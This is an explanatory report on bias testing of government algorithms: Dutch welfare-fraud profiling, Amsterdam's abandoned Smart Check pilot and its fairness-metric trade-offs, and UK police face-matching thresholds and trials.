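Counting whom a tool flags takes much less work, yet some deployers have not done even that. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged some groups disproportionately. It could have compared the people flagged with all its welfare recipients on any characteristic it had on file, without reinvestigating anybody. The city could then have used any differences to decide which groups to sample at random, although the differences would not have proved the model wrong.

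The count is harder when the deployer does not know which group people belong to. DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, checked for fraud among students who received the grant for living away from home. *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026) recounts that students with a migration background were more likely to be checked. In 2024 DUO apologised for indirect discrimination. An auditor cannot rule this out just by reading the list of criteria, and has to compare how often students from each background were checked. If the agency does not hold data on students' backgrounds, a statistics office could match the records and return only the totals for each group.

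### The call to stop profiling

The Staatscommissie, a state commission against discrimination and racism set up partly because of the benefits scandal, doubts that better testing is enough. In May 2026, it urged the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and instead check people at random or check everyone. It argues that the models learn from records of earlier selective checks, that the law sets too few limits, and that people often do not know the government has profiled them, which was also a problem with SyRI. It adds that public bodies often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks.

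A deployer can settle the last point by measurement, but the benefits office never published the necessary comparison. The alternatives to a model also have drawbacks. About 583,000 households receive childcare benefit, and the model triggered roughly 4,400 childcare reviews a year, so reviewing everyone by hand would take more than 100 times as much work. Random checks need no extra staff, but if a model does find more faults, replacing it with random checks would leave more overpayments to grow into debts, mainly for the low-income families who receive the most benefit.

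The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme wants the government, if it keeps profiling, to show that its methods have no direct or indirect discriminatory effects, test for these effects beforehand and keep monitoring for them. This is close to the argument for measuring before deployment, with the burden of proof on the deployer. The commission also supports collecting data to reveal inequality if people explicitly consent. That condition could weaken the tests, because people harmed by profiling may be the least willing to give the government more data.

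On 10 June 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (Beckerman, 2026) proposed that the House of Representatives ask the government to carry out the recommendations. The final report of the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, also from June, repeated the call to stop profiling. The government postponed its answer, promising one with its response to the final report. On 10 July, the interior minister sent the Senate the commission's latest publications, including the May report, with a covering letter (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026).

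## Whether test results hold once a tool is in use: Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of the national benefits office. Its welfare department began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. It tested the model for bias before it could affect anyone, and also measured the bias of its own caseworkers. Just before the live pilot in 2023, the model appeared fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers. Those advantages largely disappeared when the model screened real applicants, and the city abandoned it.

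### What the city set out to do

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can refer it for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, citing figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. Its internal documents list four aims: fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than the caseworkers achieved.

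In one document, the city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main purpose, because people who are overpaid benefits have to repay the excess.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that calculates each feature's contribution to the score separately and then adds them up. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, had raised the score. The 15 features also included earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity.

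The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any mistakes the investigators had made, as the childcare benefits model did. The cases were also not typical. Over half were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people on welfare.

### The first test

In May 2022, the city's data team ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

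That same month, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Leaving such information out was not enough to prevent bias in Smart Check, which used neither age nor gender.

The city also checked whom its caseworkers wrongly flagged, which few deployers do. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern, falling more often on women and Dutch nationals. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found the model more biased against vulnerable groups than the procedure it was meant to improve.

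### Why one model can be unfair to both groups

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The totals for the original model give four measures of how it treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Original model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
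|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The model wrongly flagged 44% of non-Dutch people with sound applications, compared with 26% of Dutch people with sound applications, so a non-Dutch applicant could reasonably call it unfair. A flagged Dutch applicant could also complain that the model flagged Dutch people on weaker grounds, since about 40% of the flags on Dutch people were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch people.

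Both complaints are correct because the groups had different base rates. The percentages in the table imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. For any group, the false positive rate equals

catch rate × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)].

For non-Dutch applicants this is 0.592 × 1.482 × 0.500, or 44%. For Dutch applicants it is 0.444 × 0.888 × 0.656, or 26%.

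As in the earlier example of two groups of claimants, equalising the catch rate and the false discovery rate would leave the false positive rates unequal, and more careful programming could not remove this conflict. Equalising the catch rate and the false positive rate would instead leave the false discovery rates unequal. If the city had set the false positive rate at 35% for both groups and caught half of the faults in each, 32% of the flags on non-Dutch people would have been wrong, compared with 44% of those on Dutch people.

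Equality on all of these measures at once is mathematically impossible, but a more accurate model could narrow several of the gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem by comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the last measure in the table, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags. Officials had considered what a needless investigation does to people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They thought the false discovery rate focused too much on efficiency. But equalising this measure leaves people with sound applications more likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, and the base rates were still 60% and 47%, a non-Dutch person with a sound application would have a 37%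 chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch person. The gap nearly disappears when faults are rare. With base rates of 10% and 5%, the chances would be 16.7% and 15.8%.

The law does not determine the choice for the deployer. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that both lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

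Lighthouse Reports does not specify which applications the table covers. The gap between 17.68% and 13.70% matches the 30% from the 2022 test. But base rates of 60% and 47% look more like the training data than like a population in which caseworkers flagged 7%. If the figures come from the 2022 test, either the tested applications were unusual or the caseworkers had been missing most of the faults.

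### How the city corrected the model

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could reduce the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not been, and less weight to everyone else.

In an invented example, a training set has 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled the same way. In a common version of the method, each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so each group has the equivalent of 50 cases labelled worth investigating. The remaining 60 Western applicants count as 0.83 each and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted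 data, so features that stand in for nationality become less useful for prediction.

Reweighting does not identify which of the old labels were wrong. It also sets the size of the correction based on the old data. If the two groups differ less among new applicants than they did in the training set, the same correction can be too large.

The method worked on the city's chosen measure, with Western and non-Western applicants now having almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the Pulitzer Center.

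Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased the difference. The city missed this because it did not include whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting might also fail to correct bias against people with particular combinations of characteristics. For example, a tool might wrongly flag 20% of migrant women, 10% of migrant men, 10% of Dutch women and 20% of Dutch men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 15% for migrants, for Dutch people, for women and for men. A test that checks nationality and sex separately would show no disparity, although a migrant woman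 is twice as likely as a migrant man to face a needless investigation.

The city had an earlier internal warning from a researcher named Goedhart, who compared several fairness methods there in a study finished in October 2020. In *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office CBS, Goedhart concluded that formulas meant to make an algorithm fairer "don't always deliver on their promises", and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

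Even so, the city was confident in the model. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the national list of government algorithms, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and could judge applications better than staff. The entry also listed assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

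The published accounts do not describe a second shadow run using the corrected model on new applications. The 2022 applications were a weaker test of the corrected model because the team already knew what they needed to fix. A reweighted model also flags some people the original did not, and investigators had re-examined only those the original flagged. The city could have run the corrected model on applications from early 2023 and had investigators review the results, again without consequences for anyone.

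### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's own accounts have it starting in April. During the pilot, Smart Check screened all incoming welfare applications, processing nearly 1,600. An enforcement officer first checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating, a second officer investigated it, and a member of the income department made the decision. Staff also had training and written instructions on not trusting the model too much.

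In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city had wanted fewer investigations but got more, and they were about as likely to find something as those started by caseworkers.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account of the final evaluation. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' findings, because if the number of investigations rose and the share that found a fault stayed about the same, the number that found no fault must also have risen. The two accounts may compare the pilot with different earlier periods, but the platform gives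 no figures that would show whether they do. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because it worked from detailed totals, though it had to trust the city to run the tests properly. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results, including the split between training and test data.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's government, stopped the pilot at the end of November 2023. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The projected savings would have covered that within three months. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the council, pointed out that the money could have paid for staff to contact welfare recipients in person.

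### Why the results changed

The increase in investigations is the easier part to explain. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because the training data contained far more faulty applications than the city would meet in practice. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case like those was one of them. If only 7% of new applications are worth investigating and nothing else has changed, the same score means a chance of about 9%. An application would need a score of about 0.94 to have a 56% chance. The true rate among applicants is unknown, so these figures are only illustrative. The city could have corrected this kind of error by raising the threshold.

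A higher threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. Reweighting may well explain the reversal by nationality, since the team had used it to make the model less likely to flag non-Western applicants. But the team had made no adjustment for sex, and in the tests after reweighting, men were still wrongly flagged more often than women. Something else must have caused women to be wrongly flagged more often in the pilot.

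One possible explanation is that the mix of applicants changed. The first test used applications from the pandemic, when many people suddenly lost work, while the pilot took place in an ordinary summer. The city could have checked for this without investigating anyone, by comparing the 15 features and the spread of scores in the two periods.

The investigators may also have contributed to the reversal, because their conclusions decided which flags counted as wrong. The pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch people, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged most often. Perhaps investigators were less inclined to find fault with these applicants, which would make any screening method that flagged many of them appear biased. This is speculation, but a second investigator could have tested it by judging a sample of the same files without seeing the first conclusion. Some of the reversal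 may also be chance, because a three-month pilot covers few applicants.

Both the model and the applicants changed between the first test, which used the original model, and the pilot, which used the corrected one. To separate the effects of these changes, an analyst should run both versions on both sets of applications. If the corrected model treats women and men differently only on the 2023 applications, the applicants or the investigators changed. If it does so on both sets, the correction is the more likely cause. Lighthouse Reports asked the city for totals from both versions on all its data, but still found the cause of the model's decline difficult to identify.

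### The missing comparison

Because the city had stopped using the old procedure, it could compare the pilot only with the caseworkers' earlier results. Any difference might come from the season, the job market or a new investigator as easily as from the model.

The Pulitzer Center reports that a person would review each application alongside the model. The register entry suggests that, in practice, an officer may have checked the applications the model flagged, while staff could still refer others. This is a useful safeguard, but it differs from the old procedure because these officials already knew whether the model had flagged an application.

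Amsterdam could have kept comparing the model with caseworkers in one of two ways. It could have assigned each application at random to a caseworker or to the model. Or it could have had both screen every application separately, then investigated all the applications that either flagged and a random sample of those that neither flagged. Investigators should not know who flagged a case. The second design takes more work, but it would have shown the city which cases the model and the caseworkers disagreed on and how often each was right.

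Keeping caseworkers on the job for three more months would also have helped to explain the reversal. If they had wrongly flagged women more often than men in those months, by about the same margin as the model, a fault in the model alone would have been an unlikely cause. The extra months would have cost little compared with four years of development.

### What people concluded from it

The most favourable conclusion is that testing served its purpose. The city tried a promising tool in a short pilot, found that it did not work, and stopped before it had affected many people. By contrast, the national benefits office used its model for more than six years before it properly examined whom the model selected.

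But Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No tool could meet that standard, and neither could the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision, since the city's own analysis had found them biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on bias among its staff and then postponed it several times. De Koning wanted another 12 months to refine the model. It would have been better for the city to state beforehand how much fairer or more accurate than the caseworkers the model had to be, and what would happen to the caseworkers' procedure if the model failed.

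A less comfortable reading is that the tests gave the city false confidence. Because of the results, officials believed the model was fair and told the public so, and real applicants then faced needless investigations. It is fair to blame how the city tested more than testing itself, because the training cases were not typical, the threshold did not suit the new applicants, and the corrected model went live without a new trial run.

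De Zwart thought the city should never have tried. He said it had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023, he advised the city to stop because the model would always risk automating unequal treatment, and because the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. The pilot cannot settle the first point, but it supports the second, because the model found faults at about the same rate as the caseworkers. Amnesty International went further in June 2026, calling for a ban on risk profiling algorithms in government and for public bodies to stop using them without waiting for one (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

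Welfare recipients had reached a similar view before the first test. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021 and told the city in March 2022 to end the experiment. It objected to the use of age as a risk factor, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model was meant to find serious mistakes as well as fraud, so the 3% figure does not directly measure its task. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the experiment. De Koning said there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to have agreed.

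Officials are poorly placed to guess what benefit recipients will accept. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK, who chose between a slower decision by an official and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more wary of the AI than other people. People not on benefits overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when paid for accurate guesses. The surveys concerned AI that makes the decision, so they do not show how recipients would feel about a tool that only flags applications.

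Bodaar has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart suggested using it instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city would still have to test such a tool, but a person flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter rather than a demand for their bank statements.

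## Which threshold must be tested: the UK police face-matching results

Amsterdam could have corrected part of its model's failure by raising the threshold. British police chiefs raised the threshold on their national face matching tool after a laboratory found that it produced more false matches for some groups than for others. They reversed the decision a month later because forces were getting fewer leads. The test results had not changed, but they were less reassuring at the lower threshold.

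### How the laboratory runs its tests

To study the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, the National Physical Laboratory collected the 2022 street video described earlier. Mansfield's (2023) *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* describes the method. The testers recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76 from agencies for film extras and from the police cadets. Of these, 98 described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black and 170 as white. The testers took a custody-style photograph of each person, and others with phones and ordinary cameras, indoors and outdoors. The recruits also took selfies.

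The testers then added a custody-style picture of each recruit to a database of nearly 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police. The database held about 30,000 pictures of each of six groups, which were Asian, Black and white women and Asian, Black and white men. The equal numbers stop one group from getting more false matches just because the database holds more people who look like them, though a real police database is much less balanced.

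The laboratory runs two kinds of search. In one, the recruit's picture is in the database, and the testers count how often the program finds it. In the other, they take the picture out, so anyone the program returns is a false match. The false positive rate is the share of these second searches that return at least one false match with a score above the threshold. Every supplier uses its own scoring scale, so 0.6 in one program does not mean the same as 0.6 in another.

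The laboratory calls a program equitable at a given threshold if the groups do not differ, the differences are not statistically significant, or the differences are too small to matter in use. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Differences are less likely to be statistically significant in a small test, so a program is more likely to count as equitable if the laboratory tests it on fewer people.

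### The 2023 study of NEC's software

In retrospective searches, NEC's program put the right person at the top of the list every time. Science & Technology in Policing summarises this as no demographic variation, but the result covers only searches for people who are in the database. The two forces used no threshold for retrospective searches, so a search for anyone else would always return a list of wrong matches, a false positive rate of 100% for every demographic group.

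Live face matching does use a threshold. The testers ran the program on the street video with a watchlist of 178,000 pictures, about 20 times as long as any that police had used. They chose such a long list to get enough false matches to study. Even so, they got very few at the higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Recruits with a false match |
|---|---|
| 0.64 and above | None |
| 0.62 | One |
| 0.60 | Seven |
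| 0.58 and 0.56 | More, with significantly more Black recruits than Asian or white ones |

Mansfield concluded that the program's false matches were equitable at NEC's default setting of 0.60, and recommended that forces use a setting at least that high where possible. South Wales Police used the study to help justify resuming face matching. ID Tech Wire quotes the force as saying the study confirmed that its use of the technology "does not discriminate on the grounds of gender, age or race".

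Seven people are too few to support that statement. Black people made up 29% of recruits across the three ethnic groups, so if false matches were equally likely in each group, about two of the seven would be Black. On a simple count, at least five would have to be Black for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if Black people were three times as likely as others to get a false match, five or more of the seven would be Black only about a third of the time, so the study would probably have missed the difference. The clear difference at 0.58 makes it more likely that there was also one at 0.60, which the test could not detect because false matches were too rare.

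The result at 0.64 has a similar limitation. Finding no false matches among 111 Black recruits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 27 in 1,000 against the very long watchlist. Against an ordinary watchlist of 10,000 pictures, that upper bound falls to about 1.5 in 1,000. The higher thresholds therefore protect people by making false matches rare for everyone, but the study could not show that the few remaining errors fall equally across groups.

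### The 2025 study of the national database

Police search the Police National Database with a program made by Cognitec. The database holds about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) describes a test of the program on the photographs from 2022. Testers made 3,513 searches for recruits who were in the database and 3,914 for recruits who were not.

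With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with a threshold. Every row except the last gives the number of searches that returned at least one false match, out of 1,000 searches for someone not in the database.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
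| Asian people | 0 | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
| Black people | 0 | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |
| White women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| People in the database whom the program found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, nearly 100 in every 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match, compared with one in 1,000 for white women. Liberty Investigates reported this as almost 100 times as many, but that ratio is uncertain because it depends on very few false matches among white women. The figure for Black women is also imprecise because it comes from 60 recruits, and the true rate could be from about 50 to 150 in 1,000. But chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large. An average across Black men and women would have hidden much of it, because Black men had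 only four false matches per 1,000 searches.

A threshold of 0.90 removes the false matches, but the program then misses 2% of Asian people who are in the database, 9% of white people and 13% of Black people. A miss does little harm to the person the program fails to find, but it may leave a crime unsolved.

#### Who bears the false matches

In a retrospective search, a false match directly affects someone with a photograph on file who looks similar to the person in the CCTV picture, rather than the person in the picture. The laboratory therefore also estimated which people in the database would wrongly come top of the list if the searches had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as police arrests.

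With no threshold, every search for someone not in the database returns a stranger as the top match. That stranger would be a Black woman in about 40 of 1,000 searches and a white man in about 470. At a threshold of 0.70, the numbers fall to about 12 and 38. The reduction is far greater for white men, so Black women's share of the wrongly listed people rises from 4% to 9%, although they account for 1% of the arrests.

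These figures come from a test database about a hundredth of the size of the real one. More photographs mean more chances of a close lookalike, so the national tool should produce more false matches than the laboratory test did at the same threshold. The gap between groups may also differ. If the national database has the same demographic mix as arrests, it holds about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test database and more than 80 times as many of white women. Most false matches come from the same group as the person in the search picture, so false matches would rise more steeply for white women and the ratio of 100 would probably shrink. Only a test on a database of realistic size and makeup could measure how much.

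The laboratory test used sharp photographs, most of which showed the whole face from the front. In real searches, both the search image and the stored images it is compared with are often worse. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for facial matching. With poor pictures, the right person may score below a threshold that almost everyone in the laboratory test passed.

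### How police chiefs reversed the change

*Police* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, gives part of the timeline. The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024. Liberty Investigates obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council showing that police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. After the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, and the public learned of it in December 2025.

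At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would cut the number of searches returning a potential match from 14,000 to about 3,500. Forces saw the tool becoming almost useless, and according to the documents, "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". But potential matches can be wrong, and the number of lost leads does not show how many were correct.

In an invented example, police make 1,000 searches. At the lower threshold, the program finds everyone who is in the database, and at the higher one it makes no false matches.

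| Of 1,000 searches | If 300 suspects are in the database | If 150 are |
|---|---|---|
| Results at the lower threshold | 560 | 560 |
| Of these, the right person | 300 | 150 |
| Results at the higher threshold, all correct | 140 | 140 |
| Right people lost by raising the threshold | 160 | 10 |
| False results avoided | 260 | 410 |

The fall from 56% to 14% is consistent with both columns. In the first, the higher threshold makes police miss more than half of the suspects they could have identified, which gives them a serious argument for lowering it. In the second, they miss almost none. The council could have checked which column was closer to the truth by following up a random sample of the results that the higher threshold removed. The published accounts give no sign that it did so before changing the threshold back.

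The Home Office and the council refused to tell Liberty Investigates which threshold police now use. The Home Office's summary suggests that it is about 0.80 or lower. According to the summary, the program's operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the program reaches 99% only at about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office also accepts that at the operational setting, the program is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Unless the threshold is disclosed, outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory's false positive rate for Black women at that threshold is 10% or 70%.

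### The defence and the objections

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator compares the pictures, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. Police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and must look for evidence that links the person to the crime. After the test, police chiefs reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

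These checks probably stop many errors, since reviewers only have to discard a poor match. But the laboratory left the reviewers out of its test, so its report cannot show how many false matches they catch. Their task is also hard, because the program has picked out the closest resemblances among millions of faces. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is also weak evidence, because it leaves out people whom officers questioned or investigated but did not arrest, and nobody knows how many there were.

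The APCC, which speaks for police and crime commissioners, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design" and that police had used the tool without adequate safeguards. Liberty (2025) objected that forces had kept using a system they knew to be biased. Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face matching, told Liberty Investigates that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also pointed out that false matches waste police time, which gives forces their own reason to want the missing comparison.

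The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By then, the lower threshold had been back for more than a year, so the regulator had missed the chance to ask soon after the decision why the threshold had been lowered again. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes its later audits, including one of retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police, which found both good practice and things to improve.

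According to Jones (2025), in another written answer, *Police*, the Home Office commissioned the test to help forces assure themselves that they were meeting the equality duty. Under the Bridges ruling, they could not leave that duty to a supplier. The laboratory gave forces the evidence they needed, but they still went back to a setting that the evidence counted against.

#### What the inspectorate found

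The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, gives the inspectors' main findings from that November. Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases, officers relied on a possible match without making enough other checks. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

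This weakens the Home Office's defence, which depends on officers making those checks. The findings do not give a rate, so the problem could be common or rare. Forces also failed to record some of their use of the technology, which makes it hard to trace people who became suspects because of a false match. They had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should not have been in the database could be falsely matched.

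The 74% is well above the 56% from 2024. A lower threshold would raise the share of searches with a result, but so would better pictures or a different way of counting. If police published the threshold alongside the number of searches, outsiders could at least check the first explanation.

### The replacement software

One remedy is better software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when 5.9 was current. Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias, which is plausible but would need a new test to confirm. The Home Office instead bought a program from another supplier, Idemia, for a new national service.

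Idemia's program did better than Cognitec's on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, while the highest for a false match was 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the program found everyone in the database and made no false matches, so there were no errors to compare between groups.

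The program made more errors outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men, 3.2% for white women and 3.8% for white men. These differences fell just short of statistical significance, so the program would meet the laboratory's second condition for being equitable, though a larger test might well have found them significant. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the program missed nearly 10% of the Black women in the database and 5% of the Black men, a statistically significant difference.

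Even at the loose setting, Black women had about three times as many false matches as white women, compared with a hundred times as many with Cognitec's program at 0.80. The choice of software therefore matters as well as the threshold. But the range of thresholds that produced no errors may shrink or disappear in real use. A database of 19 million pictures will probably contain closer resemblances than one of 180,000, which raises the highest scores of false matches, and blurred CCTV images lower the scores of correct matches. If these scores overlap, police will again have to choose between missing suspects and listing the wrong people.

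A Home Office spokesperson told Liberty Investigates that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test states more accurately that at some settings the groups do not differ significantly. The Home Office planned an operational trial of the algorithm in early 2026 and expected it to come into use that year. By early December 2026, the Home Office did not appear to have announced that police had switched to it.

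### Who can change the threshold

A test result applies to a particular threshold and to particular kinds of pictures and database. The deployer most needs to know at what point the result stops being true, and a report that a program "is not biased" leaves this out. For NEC's program, the result stopped being true at a threshold no more than 0.02 below the default.

Changing a threshold does not always require a new laboratory test. If the laboratory has measured each group's errors across the whole range of thresholds, as it did with Cognitec's program, someone can quickly look up the error rates at the new setting. Police chiefs already had the findings when they went back to the lower threshold. Nobody had the power to stop them, and they had no duty to tell the regulator.

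The arrangements for the new service leave this gap open. The Home Office will base its recommended settings on the laboratory's test and other evidence, but according to its summary, police forces can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". Forces will have the same reason to want a lower threshold as they had in 2024, because they see every lead they lose but few of the people affected by false matches.

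The equality assessment should therefore name the threshold and give each group's error rates at that setting. Anyone who wants to lower it should first have to show, from a sample of real searches, how many correct and false matches the change would add. Someone who does not benefit from the extra leads should decide whether to allow the change, perhaps the watchdog that the Home Office announced in November 2026. The police should also publish the threshold, so that a person they wrongly questioned could use it to find out how often the program makes that mistake. Knowing the threshold would do little to help a suspect avoid a match.

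## What a live trial must show, and how large it must be

Laboratory tests can measure how often a program confuses faces at each threshold, but not whether street cameras help the police catch anyone they would otherwise have missed. An accurate program may still bring little benefit. Two recent London trials each scanned about half a million faces and produced one false alert, but the trial in Croydon led to 173 arrests and the one at railway stations led to none.

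A police force needs evidence that live face matching is useful, even if the tool hardly ever makes a mistake. A force can reasonably decide for itself whether software that formats letters is worth its officers' time, but live face matching checks the face of everyone who walks past. Under human rights law, an interference with privacy must be necessary in a democratic society, which depends partly on what the interference achieves. In the Bridges case, the judges found the cameras proportionate partly because the possible benefits were great. A live trial lets the deployer find out whether those benefits are real.

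### The Metropolitan Police trials of 2016 to 2019

The Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments of live face matching between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, describe the last six, which University of Essex researchers watched from the control rooms and on the street. The software produced 46 alerts, and the researchers could analyse 42 of them:

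- 16 that officers dismissed after comparing the pictures
- 4 where officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd
- 14 where officers stopped the person and found that the match was wrong
- 8 where officers stopped the person and found that the match was right

Fussey and Murray concluded that eight of the 42 matches, or 19%, were verifiably correct. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate, but nobody had checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people. If the officers were right to dismiss 16 of those 20, between 19% and 29% of the matches were correct, depending on how many of the four people who got away had been correctly matched.

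The counts also give a rare measure of human review. If all 16 dismissals were right, officers rejected 16 of 30 wrong alerts and stopped an innocent person in the other 14.

One of the force's aims was to learn when live face matching could be "a viable and effective policing tactic". It measured technical performance, partly with a few volunteers at each deployment. But Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for judging usefulness, so it is hard to say which result would have led the force to abandon the tactic. Paul Wiles, then the biometrics commissioner, told Parliament that police tend to think of a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally", whereas he meant a process that ends in a decision based on the evidence.

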